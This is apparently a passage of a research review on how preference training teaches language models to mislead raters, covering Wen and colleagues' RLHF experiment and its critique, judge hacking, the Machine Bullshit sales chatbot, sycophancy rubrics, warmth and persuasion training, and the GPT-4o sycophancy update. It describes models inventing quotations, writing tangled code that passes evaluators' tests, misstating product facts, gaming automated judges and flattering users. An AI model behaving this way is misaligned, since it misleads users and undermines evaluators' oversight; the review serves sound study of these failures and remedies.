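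The researchers hired 45 freelancers for the reading questions and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. This selection should have made the evaluators harder to fool than average.

Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the full text in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. A text of average length takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they had to search for relevant passages or rely on the model's argument. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

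### Where the extra approval went

The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed after training. Approval is the share of all answers they judged correct, and the error rate is the share of all their verdicts that were wrong.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
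| General (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Test-based (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. For the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change as −1.8 points.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the trained model might have made its errors on harder questions, where any wrong answer is more tempting. Since the reading questions had two options, the model must have chosen the same wrong option before and after training, so only the argument differed. The comparison is less controlled for programming, where two wrong programs can fail in different ways.

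Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. If the verdicts were independent, the increases of 18 to 24 points have a margin of error of about 13 points. They are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

The other figures show which answers gained the extra approval. Let W be the share of all answers that were wrong but approved. Approved answers are W plus the correct answers that evaluators accepted, and errors are W plus the correct answers that they rejected. Adding the two gives

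approval + error rate = 2W + correctness.

For the general reward, W therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, almost the whole increase in approval. If correctness stayed the same in the other two settings, wrong answers also account for all the extra approval in programming. With the task-specific reward, W rose by about 11 points, and the share of correct answers that evaluators approved fell by about 5 points.

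The evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more of the correct answers too. On answers from the model with task-specific training, about half of which were correct, they did worse than a coin toss. These overall figures are noisier than a sample of 250 questions suggests, because the researchers chose 200 of the questions from cases where the two versions of the model were both right or both wrong. The other 50 had to represent all the cases where only one was right.

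Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a gullible few. The share was 71 percent with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent in programming (nine of only ten people). Evaluators didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions whichever version of the model had answered, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

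Wen and colleagues also trained control models, which they rewarded only for correct answers, and had people evaluate those models' answers to 160 of the questions. The false positive rate rose far less than it had under the imperfect rewards, so the choice of reward accounted for at least part of the effect.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented quotations and statistics, but the trained version's inventions supported its answer better, and it chose real quotations more skilfully. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. They were robots, but both versions said aliens. An evaluator objected that the starting model's quotation didn't show that the Belphins weren't robots. The trained model combined several quotations about travel beyond the stars, and the evaluator wrote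 that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

The starting model sometimes argued for one option and then for the other, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained model argued consistently for one option, and its faulty reasoning about causes was harder to spot. Of all these habits, consistency comes closest to persuasive framing in the strict sense. Wen and colleagues give examples of these habits but don't count them, so how much each one contributes is unknown.

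Training also left the model's incorrect programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied on their own tests. The programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair, the starting model's program was clearly organised but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program, a tangle of nested loops, passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the starting model's program.

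Evaluators also reported how confident they were. After the model's RLHF training, they more often accepted wrong reading answers with 100 percent confidence and wrong programs with 75 percent confidence. The programming reports are hard to interpret because the pay scheme rewarded claims of high confidence. An evaluator with an even chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75 percent and $2 by reporting "unsure." Wen and colleagues concede that they deliberately discouraged "unsure" and that the reported confidence levels aren't true probabilities.

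### Stories that the models could not see

The critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), came from researchers who had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback. They first ran the original code for reading questions with the general reward. As in the original experiment, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5 percent of the time.

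The likely reason was that the code cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o can be wrong, but it answered 92 to 95 percent of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its judgments are probably a fair guide.

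If 13 percent of the questions were answerable, a perfect reader who guessed on the rest would be right only about 57 percent of the time. Chandna and colleagues estimate from the original charts that the starting model was already right about 52 percent of the time, which would leave little room for training to improve accuracy, whatever the reward.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so they could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. This is an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' theory, in which training neglects whatever the rater can't see. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on human judgments without the stories, so it could only learn what a correct argument tends to sound like.

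The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

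### A rerun with the full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for reading questions with three changes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2, which can't process texts that long, with Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories.

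| Run | What the policy saw | What the reward model saw | Accuracy after training | Reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | Start of the story | No story | About 50% | Yes |
| All three changes | Full story | Full story | About 70% | No |
| New model and prompts only | Start of the story | No story | Near chance | No |

With the full story, optimising a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences made the policy much more accurate. The size of the gain is unclear because the critics give the starting accuracy as 36 percent in one place and 49 percent in another. Guessing between two options would score about 50 percent, well above 36, and the critics report that some early answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. Part of the rise from 36 percent therefore probably came from the policy learning to finish its answers.

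The run with the cuts restored poses problems for both sides. Accuracy stayed near chance, which supports the critics' claim that the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly without the story. But they also claim that the original pattern was "entirely due" to the missing information, and the pattern did not return when that information was removed again. Something about the new model or prompts must have been enough to prevent it. The critics fairly reply that this would only make the original finding more fragile, but their reply doesn't identify the cause.

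The new prompts may have mattered more than the critics allow. They describe a check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and include an instruction not to trust the unverified ones. If the check was still in place when the critics reinstated the cuts, the reward model could penalise invented quotations without seeing the story. That would have removed one of the main devices Wen and colleagues observed. A run that changed only the prompts could have tested this, but each run took eight expensive processors about three days, and the critics had a small academic budget.

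Their test is also stricter than the original claim. They looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rose without a matching gain in correctness. If the reward rose in the run with the cuts restored, as it did in the other two, that policy also earned higher scores without becoming more accurate.

### The authors' reply

In their reply in the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues argue that the missing information is realistic. They say human raters with little time can't check a long text either, so a reward model without the text works under similar conditions. They also point to earlier debate experiments on the same stories, in which the judges did not see the full text.

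Their own results partly support this defence. Before training, evaluators who had the text for three minutes were right only 57 to 59 percent of the time, so access to it had not helped them much. But the task-specific reward was based on judgments from people without a time limit, so time pressure does not describe that reward well. As the critics point out, judges in the debate experiments also had a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing debater, while the reward models had neither.

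The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. Raters' lack of time doesn't justify shortening the story for the model. Wen and colleagues say that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. That may be true, but a developer who noticed that seven out of eight questions had become unanswerable would surely choose shorter texts or different questions.

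The paper also told readers too little about this. An appendix leaves the story out of its list of the reward models' inputs, so the critics slightly overstate their case when they write that the paper never mentions the limited information. But the list also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so readers could not have learned from the list what either model received.

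The two sides also disagree about whether the misleading behaviour was "unintended". Wen and colleagues had contrasted their work with experiments that deliberately train models to deceive. They found, for example, that a detector that spotted a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did no better than chance on theirs. In the reply, they call their experiment a "model organism", a system built to display a problem for study, and stress that they never prompted for deception or explicitly rewarded it. A commenter on LessWrong objects that the paper presented its set-up as natural and that later papers cited it as such. Both points seem right, since the deception was unintended but the training wasn't standard.

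### Which findings survive

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so the original false positive rates still describe how people judged those particular models' answers. The critics' accuracy figures can't replace them, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. If accuracy rose from 50 to 70 percent, as in the rerun, while the false positive rate rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, as in the original, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted would fall only from about 23 to 21 percent. It is unknown whether people would have found the rerun's wrong answers more convincing than the starting model's.

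The critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF produced the effect on reading questions. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a policy can learn to defend wrong answers more convincingly when it usually lacks the information to be right and the reward model can't check. Ordinary training includes some questions like that, since users ask about things a model doesn't know and raters can't always look up. But they are presumably a much smaller share than 86 percent, and the rerun suggests that a policy that can earn reward by being right will often do so.

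Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or rerun the task-specific setting, although the same objections apply to that setting. The programming result is therefore the least undermined, but it provides the least evidence about rhetoric, because its reward came from unit tests and the evaluators saw code, not an argument.

Wen and colleagues suggest that their model may have learned to anticipate the tests people write. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a less dramatic process in a related experiment that trained models on programming exercises whose tests let some wrong programs pass. In one model family, about half of the suspect programs that earned a reward were wrong. The same wrong outputs had already appeared before training, and their share reached its long-run level within the first few training steps. Training therefore seems to have selected existing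 errors that happened to pass, rather than teaching new ones. The same may have happened with APPS, though the related experiment used different exercises and no people judged its programs.

### Later tests with automated judges

No replication with human evaluators seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later experiments give automated judges all the information needed to check an answer, so these experiments can test whether a policy exploits its judge even when nothing is hidden from the judge.

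In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. In the baseline, where the judge had no assistance, the trained model's accuracy rose to 72.6 percent, then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to correctness. Policies trained with an answer key peaked at 77.3 percent. The judge could read the whole problem and solution, but it could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself. Reward can therefore rise while accuracy falls even when the judge sees the full text, although here accuracy improved first.

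Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used much smaller models and school mathematics. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with three judges from the same model family and, as a control, with a reward for correct answers. The accuracy and acceptance figures come from 200 problems that weren't used in training, while the false positive rates come from answers to training problems.

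| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| Correct answers | 61% → 65% | – | – |

The false positive rates rose even more than Wen and colleagues' did. In one accepted answer, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The 7-billion-parameter judge had the information it needed to catch this error by redoing one sum. But Wang trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may have made the judges easier to exploit.

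When Wang measured the control on 500 problems, accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so this policy's lack of improvement under the judges was due to their rewards. The experiment doesn't support the same conclusion about a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter policy, because its accuracy didn't clearly improve under any judge or when Wang rewarded correct answers.

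## Other training experiments and released models

Wen and colleagues' reading model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues found that a model can also learn to misstate facts it has. In their simulated shop, a customer sees three products with their prices and asks a sales chatbot which one has a certain feature. Only the chatbot receives the product information, which covers eight attributes per product and marks some as "not specified".

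### Positive claims in a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with and without RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. They used 3,600 scenarios and focused on the cheapest product, because customers would be happiest to hear that it had the feature they wanted. In a third of the scenarios, the chatbot had information that this product had the feature. In another third, it had information that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it had no information either way. An automated judge classified what each answer claimed. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

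| What the chatbot's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A claim about an unspecified feature is unsupported but may be true. The claims in the last row contradict the chatbot's prompt, and after training the chatbot made them two-thirds of the time. Llama 2 7B changed similarly, with its rate of such claims rising from 22.3 to 79.1 percent for unspecified features and from 18.8 to 70.9 percent for missing ones.

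After RLHF, a "yes" from the Llama 3 8B chatbot was only slightly more reliable for customers than one from a chatbot that always said yes. The product information supported about 73 percent of the model's positive claims before RLHF and 39 percent afterwards. Always saying yes would have reached 33 percent.

Signal detection theory can describe the chatbot's claims as well as a rater's verdicts. If positive claims count as acceptances and the unspecified features are excluded, training moved the criterion from about 0 to −1.2 and lowered d′ from 2.3 to 1.5. Most of the change was therefore a greater general tendency to make positive claims, though the trained model still made them more often when they were true.

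Customers could not check the claims, so this is a clear case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. More than 80 percent of the trained model's answers received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48 percentage points.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues' measure of indifference to the truth compares the model's claims with its "internal belief". They measured belief by asking the model directly whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as the only options, and recording the probability it gave to "yes". The Bullshit Index is

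BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] · √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of statements claimed to be true. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation in which one of the two variables is yes or no.

Suppose a chatbot gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 that four products have a feature. The table shows the index for four invented ways of answering customers.

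| Way of answering | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | yes | yes | no | no | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Optimistic | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Indifferent | yes | no | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Lying | no | no | yes | yes | −0.95 | 0.05 |

In the first row, μ₁ is 0.8, μ₀ is 0.2, σ is 0.316 and q is 0.5, so r is (0.6 / 0.316) × 0.5, or 0.95. The liar gets the same index as the honest chatbot, because lying consistently requires keeping track of the truth, so a low index is a sign of honesty only if r is positive. A chatbot that said yes to everything would have no index, because there would be no μ₀.

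After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues also found that, at the same level of belief, the model made positive claims much more often after training, especially when its belief was low. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts rather than confused about them.

The comparison gives this some support, since a change in belief alone would not alter what the model claims at a given level of belief. But the optimistic row shows that the index also rises when a chatbot merely lowers its cut-off for saying yes, so the increase doesn't prove indifference. The belief question also had no "don't know" option, although that was the right answer for a third of the scenarios. Liang and colleagues concede that such probabilities may not capture a model's uncertainty. Training seems to have changed what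 the model told customers more than what it answered when asked directly.

The index is less informative for the released models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which scored 0.952 and 0.987 on a different test that used only scenarios in which the product had a known flaw. An honest model would disclose the flaw every time, so its claims wouldn't vary and couldn't correlate with anything. The published correlations also don't fit the formula. The correlation for GPT-4o-mini is −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52 rather than 0.952.

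### Which wording became more common, and which did harm

Liang and colleagues also counted their four types of misleading language before and after RLHF. BullshitEval is their own set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. The table gives the increases in percentage points.

| Test | Empty rhetoric | Weasel words | Paltering | Unverified claims |
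|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop | 39.8 | 26.8 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| BullshitEval | 9.4 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| Political questions | 6.1 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

One customer in the shop wanted a television with HDR, which improves contrast, but the information didn't specify whether any of the three sets had it. The starting model's answer noted this but still recommended one of the sets. The trained model's answer described two of the sets as "likely to have HDR capability".

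The increases were much smaller outside the shop. Either much of what the model learned was specific to selling products, or the other questions offered fewer chances to mislead.

To find out which types did harm, the researchers used a regression to predict the customer's utility, meaning how well the customer's decision served them. After RLHF, paltering was associated with a utility loss of 0.89, up from 0.49 before, and unverified claims with a loss of 0.53. Empty rhetoric and weasel words made no significant difference. The two harmful types are also the two that can change an answer's substance, so customers in this shop lost out more through missing or false information than through style.

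The regression can't show that paltering caused the whole loss. A chatbot has more reason to palter when the cheapest product lacks the feature, and a customer who buys that product will be disappointed however the chatbot describes it.

The models were small by current standards, and a larger one may behave differently. The shop was also built to create a conflict between honesty and satisfaction, so the rates measured there are weak evidence about ordinary questions. An automated judge, o3-mini, labeled the answers for the four types, and people hardly agreed with one another on those labels. *Machine Bullshit* compares the trained models only with the same models before this training. A third version, trained in the same shop with a different reward, would show how much of the change was due to rewarding immediate satisfaction. The next section discusses this further, using training on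 ratings given after the outcome is known.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the reward to test whether an automated judge with well-meant instructions could teach a model to agree with users who were wrong. From 3,602 values derived from real conversations between people and AI, they selected 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

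Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics came close to requiring it. Under the rubric for social harmony, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also got a second rubric that stressed its opposite.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps, using a method called GRPO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, the judge gives each a reward rᵢ, and the method computes

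advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the size of a lead hardly matters. Among four answers, one that scores 0.71 when the others score 0.70 gets an advantage of about 1.73, and so does one that scores 8 when the others score 7. A rubric that only slightly favours agreement can therefore have a strong influence whenever the answers are otherwise equally good.

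The trained models then answered about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement.

| Rubric used in training | Answers with inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stressed the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stressed the opposite | 36.93% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 2.95 points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and had not levelled off when the experiment ended. This is a small real example of the amplification the theory predicts.

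Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose a one-sided set of values, however. When they repeated the procedure with 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Stressing a social value is therefore not harmful in general, and the effect depends on how the rubric defines the value. Inappropriate agreement was 37.89 percent with the neutral rubric, so most of it came from something other than the stress on social values. The researchers say their result demonstrates a mechanism and does not estimate how common the problem is in deployed systems. They used one small model and no human raters.

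### Training for a warm tone

Neither experiment can show what happens when training changes only a model's manner, since their rewards directly favoured false claims or undeserved agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) came closer to testing this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound like a close and supportive friend while keeping every fact. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

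The trained models made more mistakes on questions that had nothing to do with the training conversations.

| Questions | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

Before training, error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. Training raised them by an average of 7.4 percentage points overall, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and nearly 12 when the user said they were sad. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points extends well above these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions. In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026), a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack, while most models would call the idea a hoax.

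Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers checked explanations other than warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length, errors still rose by 7.0 points on average. The most convincing check was to train two models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Their error rates ended up between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than before. Telling the same two models to be warm, without training them, also increased errors, but less consistently.

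Warmth itself therefore seems to be responsible, but it isn't clear why. The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, and a model that learns to reassure people may come to validate their beliefs too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could have learned the link from human writing, in which kindness and bluntness often conflict, or from earlier preference training. Nature published the study in April 2026 under the more cautious title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

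The training used imitation, so the study says nothing about whether raters prefer warm answers. It matters for preference training because it suggests that a reward for tone alone could make a model less accurate. The covariance formula from the theory applies to substance as well as to framing:

dE_λ[s]/dλ = w_s · Var(s) + w_f · Cov(f, s).

If warm answers tend to be less accurate, Cov(f, s) is negative, and any reward for warmth (w_f) reduces the gain in substance. If the reward for substance (w_s) is small enough, average substance falls even though no rater ever preferred a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure this covariance, because they compared different models, or one model under different instructions.

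### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, openly optimised for persuasion using human reactions. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after discussing a political issue with a language model that tried to change their minds. A language model with web search checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims from these conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

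The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N sampling with a reward model trained on actual changes of opinion instead of ratings. They also tried fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table includes a third comparison between two releases of GPT-4o.

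| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with and without the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models with and without fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 and of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting for persuasion made the Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. The reward model had a smaller effect on persuasion, averaging 0.63 points, in models that developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less variety to select from.

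The lost accuracy may have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Persuasive conversations contained more checkable claims, and a model that makes many claims may run out of reliable ones. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion didn't increase. This test is weak because such a small rise could hardly have had a visible effect. The stronger evidence is that, across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

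They conclude that the amount of information was the main source of persuasive power. Asking a model to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies, while moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply asking it to be persuasive. This leaves a smaller role for rhetoric, as did Cai and colleagues' tests of automated judges, though perhaps not as small as the researchers imply. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. It must also have selected for something else, possibly better arguments or wording.

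In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. But these models were instructed to persuade and rewarded for changing political opinions. People who rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness may reward quite different things.

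### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The two versions of GPT-4o presumably differ only in their post-training, so this training made the model more persuasive and less accurate when it argued about politics. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show which part was responsible. It published more about the next update, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated GPT‑4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later account, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, adds that OpenAI had introduced a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the changes in the update had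 weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

An invented example shows how a useful new signal can have this effect. Suppose that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.10 below a plain one, and that user feedback scores it 0.30 above. With the primary signal alone, the reward gap is −0.10. If user feedback gets 30 percent of the weight, the gap becomes

0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.30 = +0.02.

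At β = 0.1, the old gap would cut the initial odds of a flattering answer by about 63 percent, and the new gap would raise them by 22 percent. The developer may notice only that the combined reward now reflects what users like.

The news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released the update even though some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". The testers' instructions were to focus on tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well to the model in A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different groups. User approval was therefore a misleading signal both in training and in the decision to release the model.

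This is the best-documented case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product, but the evidence is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, not an experiment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI hasn't released versions of the model trained with and without the new signal. The favourable A/B tests don't show that users liked the flattery, because the update was also meant to make the model more intuitive and effective. The speed of the withdrawal suggests that people who saw the flattery repeatedly came to dislike it, which a thumbs-up on a single answer can't record.

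### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

Released models use persuasive techniques even when nobody asks them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in 6,000 conversations. The opening questions came from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. In half of the conversations, the chatbot had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so only the other 3,000 or so resemble ordinary use.

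Another language model labelled the chatbots' messages with the same 40 techniques that Cai and colleagues used. The chatbots had not been instructed to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 messages contained at least one technique. The audit also covered 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts.

| | Chatbots | Human replies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
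| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% |

The first row is less remarkable than it looks, partly because "logical appeal" covers giving reasons, which a good answer to most of these questions has to do. Logical appeal was most common in the simple explanations (82 percent). Chatbot answers also tend to be longer than Reddit comments, so they have more room for at least one technique. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

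The figure for framing is seven times the human one, but it doesn't show that preference training made framing common, because the audit includes only finished models. If a model uses framing in 34 percent of its messages, the rate before preference training may have been 10 percent or 50 percent. Models may also have learned framing from pre-training text or from the example answers they imitated before RLHF. Poungpeth and colleagues take the differences between the five models as evidence that training shapes persuasive habits. That is plausible, but the models come from different developers and differ at every stage of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

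A model's answers also depend on the topic and its instructions. In the audit, the same chatbots offered encouragement in 53 percent of messages about mental health and 20 percent of messages overall. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26 points on BullshitEval, compared with a rise of about 9 points from RLHF in a different model.

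Even comparing one model before and after RLHF could mislead, because training that rewards good answers can also reinforce the framing that appears in them. To show that framing increased because raters liked it, a researcher would also need to train a copy of the model on verified correctness and find that framing increased less in that copy.

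## Tests of ways to reduce the effect

Developers can try to weaken the effect of persuasive framing by changing how people rate, when they rate, or what a judge reads first. They can also repair the reward model or automated judge directly. A remedy that only makes raters suspicious will lead them to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Ruling this out requires the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, and many of the tests don't report both.

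### Time, sources and help with checking

More time helps when a rater can find the answer by reading. Pang, Parrish and colleagues, who built the QuALITY data set in 2022, found that people who read the whole text without hurry answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly. Under a tight time limit, people could answer only about half. Nobody was arguing for a wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't show how well time protects a reader against persuasion. The benefit can also be lost in the reward model, before the policy is trained. Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, but its input didn't include the stories.

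Giving raters access to sources has a similar weakness. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could search the web, but they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers. Showing raters the relevant passages may work better. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer. Readers who hadn't read the whole text were no more accurate when they saw these arguments, but they were more accurate when they saw short extracts that people had selected from the text. Someone has to choose the extracts honestly, though, and the model that Wen and colleagues trained became good at choosing misleading ones.

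Scoring facts separately from overall quality should stop a good impression from hiding errors. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' quality ratings with errors that others had marked to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so a single score could easily hide them. With a separate score for facts, the developer can decide how much such errors should count.

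However, raters who give separate scores may still let one judgment influence another. In Hosking and colleagues' attention check, the people marking errors gave no overall score, but a bad impression of an answer still apparently affected their judgments of fact and self-contradiction. They did not report more repetition or formatting errors, so a bad impression may mainly affect judgments that take effort to check. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters as a partial solution, but did not test these.

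There is better evidence for helping raters check answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct program. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they were not just being stricter than the model.

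The more recent *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI advisers help people judge claims about COVID-19 that they already have opinions about. Participants were about 10 percentage points more accurate with two advisers arguing opposite sides than with a single adviser. This is encouraging for rating work, but the participants were judging public claims, not comparing chatbot answers.

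### Rating after the outcome is known

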